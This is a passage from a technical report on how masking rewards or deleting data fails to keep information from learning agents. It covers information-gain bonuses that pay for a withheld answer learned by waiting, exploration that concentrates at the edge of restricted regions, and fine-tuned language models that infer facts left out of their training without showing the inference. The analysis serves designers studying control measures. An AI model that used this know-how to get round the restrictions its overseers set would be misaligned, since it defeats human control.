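The table compares this belief with two measures of error. The average error is the probability of a wrong answer if the agent says "never" unless it has heard the alarm. The worst-case error is that of the best decoder.

| Alarm ticks so far | Belief in "never" if all were silent | Average error | Worst-case error |
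|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 80.0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 50% |

The worst-case error stays the same because the alarm could always sound after the last tick the agent has heard. A Bayesian agent also considers that possibility, but halves its weight after each tick.

The disagreement requires infinitely many possible delays. If only finitely many possibilities exist, each with positive prior probability, the error in any one of them can't exceed the average error divided by its probability, so the worst-case error must vanish along with the average. For example, if everyone knew that the alarm would ring within ten ticks or not at all, ten silent ticks would settle the matter by either standard.

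The philosophical question of whether all ravens are black has the same structure, since a counterexample may turn up eventually or never. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, explains that no method can guarantee the right answer after a fixed number of ravens. But answering "yes" until a counterexample appears, and "no" afterwards, will eventually give the right answer in every possible world and continue to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) adds that an inquirer using this method may never be certain of having reached the truth, and cites William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when that happens.

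The worst-case error should give little reassurance to a designer who wants to keep the answer secret. It means only that the agent has no guarantee of being right, and an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure can still act on its belief. Half the time the alarm rings, and the agent then knows the answer for certain.

The speed of the leak depends on the prior. Suppose the chance that a working alarm is still silent after $m$ ticks were $1/(m+1)$ instead of $2^{-m}$. After ten silent ticks, the agent would then be only 91.7 per cent sure that the alarm will never ring, and it would need about a thousand to reach 99.9 per cent.

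### Masking the inspection

Viteri and colleagues don't consider masks, so we add one to their example. Suppose a designer marks the inspection reading as restricted and sets its bonus to zero, leaving the bonuses for all other readings unchanged. The bonus is information gain in bits, with no discounting for now.

The agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. One bit is about whether the alarm will ring. If it rings, its delay carries 2 more bits, but it rings only half the time, so the delay adds 1 bit on average. The table gives the total bonus in several possible runs.

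| What the alarm does | Inspecting, no mask | Inspecting, masked | Playing, with or without the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rings | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rings at the first tick | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rings at the second tick | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Rings at the tenth tick | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Average over the prior | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Without the mask, the two routes earn the same average reward. Lidayan and colleagues explain why. The expected information gain from an observation is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, so undiscounted information gain is a potential-based reward whose potential is the agent's certainty. The total of any such reward depends only on the potential at the start and the end. Both agents start with 2 bits of uncertainty and approach 0, so both earn 2 on average.

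The mask deletes one term from the inspecting agent's sum, so the total no longer depends only on where the agent's beliefs start and end. The inspecting agent's total is 1 bit lower than the playing agent's in every run. An agent that maximizes this bonus will therefore avoid inspection, as the designer intended.

The agent then receives the withheld bit for learning the same answer by waiting. In a run where the alarm never rings, it receives 0.415 bits for the first silent tick, 0.263 for the second and 0.152 for the third. After ten ticks, it has received a total of 0.9986 bits for becoming almost sure that the answer is "never". Without the mask, it would have received exactly 1 bit for getting that answer by inspecting.

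By the chain rule, the playing agent's expected bonus at each tick is the sum of two parts. The first is information about the withheld answer, which is whether the alarm will ring, and the second is information about the delay for an agent that already knows it will. An inspecting agent receives only the second part. At the first tick the playing agent expects 0.81 bits, of which 0.31 is about the withheld answer and 0.5 is about the delay. Its expected total for the withheld answer reaches 0.72 bits after three ticks and 0.99 after ten, and over all ticks it is exactly 1 bit, so the mask has moved the whole reward for that answer from the restricted observation to the permitted ones.

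Barring inspection outright would leave the agent on the same route with the same bonuses. Restricting every state in inspection mode would have the same effect, and would reduce the total for an agent that inspects to 0.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the bonus for the inspection reading counts in full because it comes at the first step, while the bonus at the $n$-th alarm tick is multiplied by $\gamma^{2n}$. The table gives average totals calculated from the paper's formulas for each tick.

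| Discount factor | Inspecting, no mask | Inspecting, masked | Playing | Part of the playing total that is for the withheld answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.68 | 0.68 | 1.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.99 | 1.96 | 0.96 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Viteri and colleagues prove that, without a mask, any discounting breaks the tie in favour of inspecting, because inspecting delivers the answer sooner. With the mask, the agent prefers playing at every discount factor, because an agent that plays has more left to learn and so expects a larger bonus at every tick.

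Discounting also shrinks the reward that the mask moved. At a discount factor of 0.5, learning the withheld answer by waiting is worth only a tenth of a bit, so a modest task reward could outweigh it. But the agent doesn't need an incentive to hear the alarm. It observes every tick whatever it does, so its beliefs after ten silent ticks are the same at any discount factor.

### Other rewards for changes in belief

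Viteri and colleagues study two other rewards, which show how much this result depends on the formula. The first adds up the squared changes in the agent's probabilities and behaves like information gain. Both routes earn 2/3 without a mask. Masking reduces the reward for inspection by 1/3, and an agent that plays earns that full 1/3 by waiting.

The second adds up the absolute changes. Inspecting earns 2 without the mask and 1 with it, while playing earns about 1.63. The agent still switches to playing, but by waiting it recovers only 0.63 of the 1 that the mask withheld.

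Absolute changes are not necessarily a safer basis for a masked bonus. They give less reward for gradual learning in some cases, but they can also give too much for an answer that arrives in pieces. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can either learn four random bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. The absolute reward is 1.875 for learning all four and 3 for learning only three.

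Researchers now use rewards of this general type to train language models. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play Twenty Questions, with a bonus after each question based on

$$\Delta\text{Belief}_t = \log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

where $b_t$ is the probability the model gives to the secret word. The 4-billion-parameter version found the word in 34 per cent of games, compared with 24 per cent when only the final result earned a reward. If a designer masked the bonus for asking whether the secret is an animal, the model could probably earn much of it back by asking whether the thing breathes. The changes in log-probability add up to the same total if the model ends with the same belief. In training, however, Auzina and colleagues count decreases as zero, so a roundabout series of questions could even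 earn more than a direct one.

### Paying only for the delay

A target mask would remove the incentive more effectively than a location mask. The designer could use the stricter version from the corridor-light example and reward only the information each observation would add for someone who already knew whether the alarm will ring. The inspection reading then earns nothing, and each tick gives both agents the same expected reward for information about the delay. Both routes earn 1 bit without discounting, and they earn equal rewards at every discount factor.

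This removes the reward for learning the withheld answer, but it also removes the reason to avoid inspection. An indifferent agent may or may not inspect. If it plays instead, it still hears the alarm, and ten silent ticks leave it 99.9 per cent sure of the answer. To keep the answer from the agent, the designer would have to block the alarm signal or end the run early, though even one tick reveals 0.31 bits.

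### Bonuses that never paid for the answer

The mask makes even less difference with a count-based bonus. Viteri and colleagues count how often the agent has seen each of the four digit-colour combinations, and they use two of the same four labels for the alarm observations. Each observation earns the usual count-based bonus for its label, starting at 1.

Once an agent has inspected, almost everything it observes has the same label, because the display is off and the alarm is nearly always silent. At most two observations in its whole history have any other label. Over 64 steps, its total bonus can't exceed about 16.4. An agent that keeps pressing the second play button sees two colours in turn as well as the silent alarm, and averages more than 23. Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips inspection. (They chose 64 for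 convenience, so the true threshold may be lower. Over an infinite run the total is infinite for every policy, and the comparison breaks down.)

That result involves no mask. If the designer adds one, the inspecting agent loses the bonus of 1 for its first reading, but playing was already the better choice. The first reading would have earned 1 whichever button the agent pressed, since every label is new at that point. A mask can remove an incentive to learn something only if the bonus rewarded that knowledge, and this bonus rewarded variety in the labels. Caron and colleagues note that count bonuses can also be interpreted as information gain for an agent that models how often each observation occurs. On the alarm machine, that information concerns the frequencies of digits and colours, and the agent already knows the rule that governs them.

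Rewards for surprise lead to the same choice, because the active display is another noisy TV. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that noise distracts agents that seek entropy, or unpredictability. Viteri and colleagues show that such an agent skips inspection at every discount factor below 1. The same is true of an agent rewarded for empowerment, which is how much its actions influence what it observes next, because only an active display responds to its buttons.

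None of these agents would inspect even without the mask, so masking inspection doesn't affect their choice. A designer who runs an agent only with the mask may wrongly credit the mask for the lack of inspection, which running the same agent without the mask would reveal.

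## Why exploration concentrates at the edge of a restricted region

The delivery robot in the corridor example kept a separate count for every cell, so leaving the office unvisited had no effect on the corridor's bonus. Most working agents can't do this because, as *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the probability of revisiting exactly the same state in a continuous space can be zero. They rely on estimates that treat similar states as partly the same. If an office is unvisited, the permitted states beside it therefore look newer than other states the agent has visited just as often. An agent that follows its bonus will make extra visits to them, a tendency called edge concentration in this report.

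Nobody appears to have measured how often agents visit the states around a masked region. The argument that exploration concentrates at the edge is therefore based on arithmetic, video-game agents that lingered near danger, and many studies of the outer edges of search domains.

### Shared novelty and the edge cell

One common estimate is the pseudo-count, which *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced. The agent trains a density model, which gives each state a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. Suppose the model gives a state probability $\rho$ before a visit and $\rho'$ just after it. If the model were a plain tally, these would be $N/n$ and $(N+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the total number of visits to all states. Solving for $N$ gives the pseudo-count:

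$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one visit raises the probability of a spot in the corridor from 0.02 to 0.021, the spot's pseudo-count before that visit was about 20. Visits to similar places can produce this count even if the robot had never stood on that exact spot.

A simpler estimate, invented for this example, shows what happens next to a restricted region. Permitted cells lie in a line and are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, starting from the office wall. The cells on the other side of the wall are restricted. The estimated count of a cell is half its own visits plus a quarter of each neighbour's:

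$$\tilde N(i) = \tfrac12 N(i) + \tfrac14 N(i-1) + \tfrac14 N(i+1)$$

Suppose the robot has visited every permitted cell 100 times and has never entered the office. An interior cell has an estimated count of $50 + 25 + 25 = 100$ and a bonus of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$. Cell 1 has an unvisited neighbour, so its count is $50 + 0 + 25 = 75$ and its bonus is 0.115. Whenever the permitted cells have equal numbers of visits, Cell 1's count is 75 per cent of an interior cell's and its bonus is 15 per cent larger.

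The first cell inside the office has an estimated count of 25, so without a mask it would give a bonus of 0.2. An unmasked robot would enter, and its visits to the office would soon raise cell 1's count to normal. A masked robot lacks this incentive, so the low count at the edge can last as long as the mask works. A hard constraint would have the same side effect, because it also leaves the office unvisited.

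The extra 15 per cent overstates how rarely the robot has visited cell 1, but it can be correct as a measure of uncertainty. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) studies agents that weight past experience by how close it was to the present state and action. Its proofs assume that rewards and transitions change gradually from place to place. Under that assumption, a visit to one cell is evidence about its neighbours, and there is less evidence about cell 1 than about cell 5, so the larger bonus correctly reflects greater uncertainty.

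### How the slope draws the robot in

Sharing changes the bonus of only one permitted cell in this example, but planning spreads the effect further. Suppose the robot may stand still, the discount factor is 0.9 and the bonuses stay fixed for the moment. Standing in an interior cell is worth $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$, while standing in cell 1 is worth 1.155. If the robot is $k$ steps from cell 1, walking there and staying is worth

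$$1 + 0.155 \times 0.9^{\,k-1}$$

This is 1.10 from five steps away and 1.06 from ten. The value therefore slopes upwards all the way to the office wall.

The robot's visits then flatten the slope. Each extra visit to cell 1 adds 0.5 to that cell's count and 0.25 to cell 2's. After 50 extra visits, cell 1 has a count of 100 and the same bonus as the interior, while cell 2 has a count of 112.5 and a bonus of only 0.094. By then the robot has visited the edge 50% more often than any other cell. The excess keeps growing, because if the robot adds another 100 visits to every interior cell, it has to add 150 to cell 1 to keep the bonuses level.

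In a corridor of five cells between two restricted offices, a robot that could jump to whichever cell had the largest bonus would eventually visit only cells 1, 3 and 5. Each end cell would get a third of the visits instead of a fifth. The robot would skip cells 2 and 4 only because of the chosen weights, and a robot that has to walk couldn't skip them.

The masked zero makes a robot that moves imprecisely less likely to stay at the edge than a precise one. Suppose some of the robot's attempts to stay in cell 1 land it in the office, where it earns nothing before coming straight back. Ignoring discounting, the edge stops being worthwhile once this happens on more than about 15 per cent of attempts.

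### Random network distillation and the skulls

In 2018, Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, the bonus used in the cliff-walking experiments. The program creates two neural networks. The target network $f$ has random weights that never change. The predictor $\hat f$ trains on the agent's observations to reproduce the target's output, and the bonus for an observation $x$ is the error that remains:

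$$b(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The target's output has no meaning, but it is fixed for each observation, so the predictor can learn it. A screen that shows coin tosses stops giving a bonus once the predictor has learned the target's output for heads and for tails.

Visiting a state also lowers this bonus for similar states. In one test, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros plus a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of that digit it trained on, the smaller its error on new images of the digit.

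The method was a major advance on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. The best agent that received both the bonus and the game score often found 22.

Burda and colleagues noticed that once an agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents behaved similarly in another game, Pitfall!. The researchers tentatively suggest that this happens because dangerous states are hard to reach and so make up very little of the agent's past experience.

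That explanation relies on rarity, not sharing. The agent can stand on a safe ledge indefinitely but can't stay beside a skull for long, so the skull remains relatively new. The training may also have contributed, because the researchers did not cut off future bonuses when a game ended, a choice that improved exploration. An agent that died therefore lost little more than the time it took to get back. The researchers describe what they saw but give no visit counts or comparison that could separate these causes, so their account is good evidence that bonus-driven agents can linger at a dangerous edge, but weak evidence about why.

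The same paper describes a second kind of lingering, with a clearer cause. For comparison, the researchers trained agents whose bonus was the error in predicting the next observation. In Montezuma's Revenge, such an agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the previous action at random, so an agent close to the boundary couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, and its prediction error there never went away.

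A restricted doorway could trap a masked robot in this way. Suppose the robot's wheels slip, so that half of its attempts to stop at the threshold leave it in the corridor and half leave it in the office. As with the coin toss, the best prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The mask removes the bonus only when the robot ends up in the office, so the robot earns 0.125 per attempt on average, and this bonus never fades.

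Newer experiments also suggest that unpredictability draws curious agents towards danger. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) built a grid world with lava, which ends the episode, and ice, on which the agent slips at random. Each agent ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps. The agent with an information-gain bonus discovered the most, but it kept trying to predict the ice perfectly and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment, or control over what happens next, stayed where it started and never died. Adding the two rewards together gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths, though the benefit was smaller for agents that had to learn a representation of the world from images.

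The first set of agents in that study kept separate counts for every position and direction, so shared novelty can't explain the deaths. The study supports the more limited point that curiosity alone doesn't make an agent keep its distance from a dangerous edge.

### Why model uncertainty peaks at the edges

In *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected error of random network distillation, which supplies the video-game bonus, equals the variance of an ensemble up to a constant factor. An ensemble is a set of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. With a specially designed target network, the errors also match the uncertainty of a Bayesian model. The result is an idealization because real networks are finite and learn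 features, which the theory rules out, but it suggests that the bonus will be largest where a model's variance is largest.

Researchers have studied where that happens in Bayesian optimization, a method for finding the best settings of a machine or program when every trial is expensive. The method usually fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far. It then chooses the next trial with an acquisition function, a score that combines the predicted result $\mu$ with the uncertainty $\sigma$. One such score, for a search that wants the lowest result, is

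$$\alpha(x) = \mu(x) - \lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

The next trial goes to the point with the lowest score, so a larger $\lambda$ means more exploration. The term $\lambda\sigma$ acts as an exploration bonus.

A point in the middle of the search domain can have trials on every side, but a point on the edge can have them only on the inside. With the exponential kernel, the middle of the office kept 46 per cent of its variance when the robot had a noiseless reading half a length-scale away on each side. A point at the end of the line, with only one such reading, keeps 63 per cent. The imbalance gets worse with more dimensions. Jarl, Sjölund and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that only about $2^{-D}$ of a corner's neighbourhood lies inside a $D$-dimensional box, which is one eighth in three dimensions.

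The wall of a restricted office should have the same effect if the robot takes no readings beyond it. The effect should also depend on the wall's shape. On a floor plan, restricted space fills half of the area immediately around a point beside a straight wall, a quarter at the office's outer corner, and three quarters in a permitted nook where two restricted walls meet at a right angle. Such nooks should attract a curious robot most.

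In experiments, the attraction to edges is strong. Jarl and colleagues let an algorithm choose each trial for its expected information gain. In two dimensions, 56 to 58 per cent of its trials fell within 0.05 of an edge of the unit square, compared with 20 per cent for an evenly spread design. In three dimensions, 84 to 99 per cent fell that close to a face of the cube, compared with 27 per cent for an evenly spread design. On a sphere, which has no edges, the algorithm performed almost exactly as well as a rule that always measures at the point farthest from all earlier ones. On the square and cube, it could do worse than a design fixed in advance, very probably because of the edges.

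This attraction comes from the position of the trials, not their results, because the variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings doesn't depend on the measured values. *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026) tested two scores that reward a trial for reducing uncertainty across the whole domain. These scores moved the preferred trials off the edge, but only to a band further in. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) proves that with a Bayesian linear model, the most common acquisition functions always choose a point on the boundary.

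Information about the task can overcome the tendency to explore near the edge. Bånkestad and colleagues scored each point by its predicted result plus twice its uncertainty. With this score, the chosen point was near the boundary 48 per cent of the time after 5 starting points, 40 per cent after 10, and 15 per cent after 25, which is about the rate random choice would give. When they scored points by uncertainty alone, the chosen point was always near the boundary, however many starting points there were. A robot that still has a strong task reward should therefore concentrate less at the edge than one driven by curiosity alone.

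### The cost of searching the corners first

Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, measured how many evaluations this habit wastes. They drew a random function on an 11 by 11 by 11 grid (1,331 points) and counted the evaluations an optimizer needed to find the best point. The optimizer started with randomly placed trials, then used expected improvement, which scores a new trial by how much it should beat the best result so far. They gave it the exact kernel that had generated the function, so a poor model could not cause any waste. They averaged 100,000 runs for each number of starting points.

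| Random starting points | Average total evaluations |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 94 |
| 16 | about 76 |
| 35 | about 81 |

With one starting point, the optimizer tended to visit the corners farthest from it before moving inwards, although the best point was well inside the grid. A reading at a corner gave very little information about the rest of the grid, because the kernel's length-scale was only one grid step. Scattered starting points reduce uncertainty everywhere, including near the corners, so the optimizer is less likely to go there, but using too many wastes evaluations on random places. Cheon and colleagues offer this explanation as one that fits their results, but they do not prove it.

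Considering the next two trials together also helped. This version needed about 73 evaluations at best, with 11 starting points. The calculation could include the fact that a trial in a corner would leave most of the search still to do.

The number of starting points made almost no difference to Thompson sampling, which has no separate term for uncertainty. At each step it draws one random function that fits the data so far and goes to that function's best point. This point is usually in the interior, whereas the point with the largest variance is usually a corner. Thompson sampling did worse overall than the other methods in these experiments, perhaps because its random draws can miss good points. Like R-MAX, it also has no bonus for the mask to set to zero, so a designer who switched to it to avoid edge concentration would need another way to keep the agent from exploring the office.

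In *Correcting Boundary Over-Exploration Deficiencies in Bayesian Optimization with Virtual Derivative Sign Observations*, Siivola, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) took a different approach for minimization problems in which the best setting is unlikely to be on the boundary. When the optimizer proposes a point within 1 per cent of the domain's width from the boundary, the program skips the trial and adds a made-up observation, recording only that the function rises towards the boundary at that point. The program then updates the model, and the optimizer proposes a new point.

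On 100 random functions of three variables, this method did at least as well as the standard one, and it did better at tuning the training of an image classifier. It did slightly worse when the researchers deliberately placed the minimum on the border. A variant that checked whether the data supported each made-up observation avoided most of that drop in performance.

The fix would not work for a robot that follows only its exploration bonus. The made-up observations change the predicted result near the border, but Siivola and colleagues note that they do not reduce the variance there as real observations do. A robot that seeks variance would therefore still explore the border as much as before.

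### A cost limit is a different kind of boundary

A 2026 theorem about safe reinforcement learning could be mistaken for a proof of edge concentration. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that maximizes reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a budget $d$. They assume a finite set of states and actions, at least one policy within the budget, and that every policy with the highest possible reward would exceed the budget. Their boundary-optimality theorem says that every best policy within the budget then spends all of it:

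$$J_c(\pi^\star) = d$$

where $J_c$ is the expected discounted cost.

The proof mixes two policies. Suppose the budget is 2, a cautious policy earns a reward of 5 at a cost of 1, and the policy with the highest reward earns 9 at a cost of 5. If the agent follows the cautious policy three times out of four and the other policy the rest of the time, its average cost is $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 5 = 2$ and its average reward is 6. (A single policy that depends only on the current state can produce the same averages.) The cautious policy therefore wasn't the best within the budget. The same argument rules out any policy that leaves part of the budget unused.

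The boundary in this theorem is a budget limit, not a physical place. If each step in the restricted office counts 1 against a budget of 2, the best policy uses the whole budget by entering the office, and it may spend no time beside the wall. If the budget is 0, every policy that stays out of the office meets the limit exactly, whether the robot waits by the office door or at the far end of the building. The theorem doesn't determine where the robot will wait.

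Designers who treat a budget as a safety margin risk having it used up. Fan and colleagues' training method deliberately pushes the cost up when it is below the limit, because unused budget may mean lost reward. A designer who allows two steps in the office, hoping the robot will use none, should expect it to use both if the office is useful.

### Buffers, tapers and count corrections

A designer could try to prevent exploration from concentrating at the edge by widening the mask, fading it in gradually or correcting the counts near the wall. The line of cells shows what each would do. In the table, the robot has visited every permitted cell 100 times unless the column or the text gives a different count.

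| Cell, counting from the office wall | No remedy | One-cell buffer, still visited | One-cell buffer, unvisited | Taper | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A buffer extends the mask to cell 1. If deliveries still take the robot through that cell, cell 2 has normal neighbours and the peak disappears. But if the robot has no other reason to go there, cell 1 becomes as unvisited as the office, and the same 15 per cent peak appears at cell 2. Moving the peak may still be worthwhile, since readings taken further from the office reveal less about it, but the designer gives up whatever the robot would have learned in the buffer.

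A taper multiplies the bonus by a factor that rises gradually with distance from the office, here ¼, ½ and ¾ in the first three cells and 1 after that. Huang and colleagues' acceptability factor for the robot hand was a taper of this kind, based on the force of an impact. The robot initially drifts away from the wall, and the untapered bonuses of the neglected cells rise until the tapered ones are close to the interior level. A tapered bonus equals the interior bonus when the estimated count is 100 times the square of the factor, so the counts assumed in the table are about 6, 25 and 56 visits for the first three cells. The taper has made the peak smaller and moved it three cells from the wall, to cell 4, where the bonus is 6 per cent above normal.

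A count correction adjusts the estimate itself. In cell 1, only three quarters of the weight in the formula falls on permitted cells, so the program divides the count of 75 by 0.75 and gets 100. Bånkestad and colleagues mention a similar method in image filtering, which rescales the result near the edge of a picture to make up for missing pixels. The count correction removes the peak completely when the permitted cells are visited equally often. But the designer has to know the weights, and a neural network has no explicit list of them.

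For a Gaussian process, Jarl and colleagues calculate the correction in advance with a geometric equalizer. It averages the model's variance at each point over many imaginary sets of evenly spread readings, then scales down the score wherever that average is higher than at the centre of the domain. Across 18 test problems, the corrected algorithm always did better than the farthest-point rule, but the uncorrected one did not always do so. A designer could make a similar correction around a restricted office by placing the imaginary readings only in permitted areas, though nobody seems to have tried it.

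However, giving every location the same average bonus doesn't guarantee that they are visited equally often. Bånkestad and Sjölund (2026), in *Understanding Hidden Spatial Preferences in Bayesian Optimization*, explain that an optimizer picks the location with the highest score, and which location that is depends on how much the scores vary between sets of readings as well as on their average. They measured how unevenly the chosen points were spread, from 0 (perfectly even) to 1 (as uneven as possible). The uncorrected rule scored about 1 in three or more dimensions. Equalizing the average bonus reduced this to between 0.5 and 0.8, and a weighting tuned directly to spread out the choices typically reached 0.1 to 0.2.

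Corrections can also postpone visits to the edge rather than prevent them. On one standard test function, Levy, Bånkestad and Sjölund's corrected rules did better at first because they spent fewer trials near the edge. This left the uncertainty there unresolved until later, and the uncorrected rule finished slightly ahead.

Another possible correction treats the office as a mirror image of the corridor. In the line of cells, this gives cell 1 an imaginary neighbour with 100 visits, so its count is exactly 100. Bånkestad and colleagues tried a mirror-image kernel for Gaussian processes, but it removed only 7 per cent of the excess uncertainty near the boundary in two dimensions and 28 per cent in six. Most of the excess remains because the reflections add no new readings.

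Too many imaginary visits would have the opposite effect. A masked state has the same bonus as a state visited infinitely often, so a programmer might implement the mask by storing a very large count for the office. With a stored count of 1,000, cell 1 would have an estimated count of 325 and a bonus of 0.055. The mask would then unintentionally lower bonuses in the corridor too.

### When edge concentration is harmless

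Extra visits to the edge can be useful if there is something worth finding there. Bånkestad and Sjölund tested this on an artificial three-dimensional landscape with several low points, where they could choose which one was the lowest. Corners made up 2.5 per cent of the space, but the uncorrected rule spent 60 per cent of its first five trials there. When the lowest point was near a corner, this rule reached its neighbourhood in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 17 to 33 per cent for the corrected rules. When the lowest point was in the interior, the uncorrected rule reached it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 50 to 69 per cent for the corrected rules. Similarly, if the corridor beside the office has the most useful permitted information in the building, the designer would want the robot to spend extra time there.

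In other cases the extra visits are merely wasteful. In one test, Bånkestad and Sjölund used a simulated robot that pushed objects and had an angle as one of its settings. Two opposite edges of the search domain represented the same angle, yet the uncorrected rule used many trials at the edges. This did not harm the robot, but it slowed its learning.

Edge concentration matters for a mask when the robot can learn about the office from the edge or might enter by accident. Extra visits matter most for learning when each reading is noisy and adds a little information. They add nothing if the wall is opaque, and may add nothing if it is glass, because the first visit may show the robot everything. The risk of accidental entry also accumulates over visits. If each visit to cell 1 carries a 1 per cent chance of slipping into the office, the 50 extra visits in the example carry about a 40 per cent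 chance of at least one entry.

A designer can check for the problem before deployment. Bånkestad and colleagues propose a test that needs no task. It generates many random sets of past readings, runs the algorithm on each set to get its next choice, and records how far that choice is from the boundary. For a mask, the relevant distance would be to the nearest restricted state. The designer should compare the results with those of random choice, because a large share of the permitted states may lie near an edge anyway. In a cube, for example, 27 per cent of the volume lies within a twentieth of the cube's width of a face.

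## Language models that work out facts left out of their training

A robot beside a restricted office learns about it from readings that correlate with what is inside. Similarly, a language model can infer a fact even if its developers delete every document that states it, because the documents they keep may still contain evidence for it.

Deleting a document is a stronger step than masking an exploration bonus, because a model never trains on a deleted document, while a masked robot that passes through the office still trains on what it sees there. If a model can recover a fact from the documents that remain, an agent with a mask could recover it too, because the mask leaves those documents in place. But a deletion that works is no evidence that a mask would work, since a masked agent may still read the restricted documents.

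### The unnamed city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could work out a fact that no training document states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which means they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The examples gave distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five places identified only by random numbers, such as City 50337. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the numbered place, so the model couldn't just pick the nearest name. The researchers also added noise to the distances so the figures wouldn't match any the model had memorized.

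Together, these examples determine the answer. If City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney, it lies on a circle around Sydney. The distance to another city narrows this to two points at most, and a third distance usually identifies which one. The models saw 5,045 examples for each place, more than enough to average out the noise.

When the researchers asked which cities the numbers stood for (City 50337 was Paris), ten fine-tuned models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average. Guessing among the five cities would have scored 20 per cent. The models could also use what they had learned to answer questions about food, which the fine-tuning examples never mentioned. When asked to choose a common food of the unnamed place, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent.

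The training in this experiment resembled a target mask because it adjusted the models only to get distances and directions right, never to name a city. The models still learned the cities' identities, probably because a single location predicts thousands of distances. The robot learned about the office from the corridor light in the same way.

The models seem to have worked out the cities during fine-tuning, not when they were questioned. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in an ordinary GPT-3.5's prompt and asked it the same questions, without letting it reason in writing, it essentially failed. A developer who read everything the fine-tuned models wrote would therefore not have seen them make the inference.

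### Five tasks

Treutlein and colleagues tried four other hidden facts, and the results varied widely.

| Task | What the examples gave | What they left out | What GPT-3.5 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city each place was | The right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin tosses | How biased each coin was | Little in absolute terms, but more than the baseline |
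| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions | The formulas | Most of the simple formulas, few of the harder ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two unnamed functions, mixed at random | Which two functions they were | Little in absolute terms, but more than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Each hidden digit | The right digit with 80% probability |

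For most questions, the baseline was how often a model gave the same answer when asked about something else. With 19 functions, a model that ignored the function's name and always gave one of the 19 formulas, such as "add 14", would be right one time in 19 by luck.

The coin task shows that a model can combine evidence scattered across many training examples. Each example contained very few tosses, and it takes at least 122 tosses to tell with 90 per cent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The models seldom stated the right bias outright, but those trained on the 80 per cent coin gave the answer "80 per cent" a higher probability than those trained on the 70 per cent coin did. From these probabilities, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models had trained on.

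The parity task requires the hardest kind of inference for a document filter to prevent. Suppose that three hidden digits are each 0 or 1, and that one document shows the first two have an odd sum, another that the last two have an even sum, and another that all three have an odd sum. None of these documents alone reveals anything about the middle digit, so a filter that examined one document at a time would have no reason to delete any of them. But since the first two digits and all three digits both have odd sums, the last digit must be 0. The middle digit must then also be 0, and the first must be 1.

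Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on every task except functions, which would have cost too much. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them, it had learned the training examples no better than GPT-3.5 had, so the improvement came from what it inferred. They repeated the parity result with Llama 3, an open model from Meta.

The researchers didn't conclude that 2024 models could rebuild dangerous knowledge in this way. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the questions, and a real case would require a much more complicated inference. The examples were also made for the experiments, whereas the evidence in ordinary training text is mixed with a vast amount of irrelevant material. But ordinary text is more varied, which might make such inferences easier.

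### Later work on the same ability

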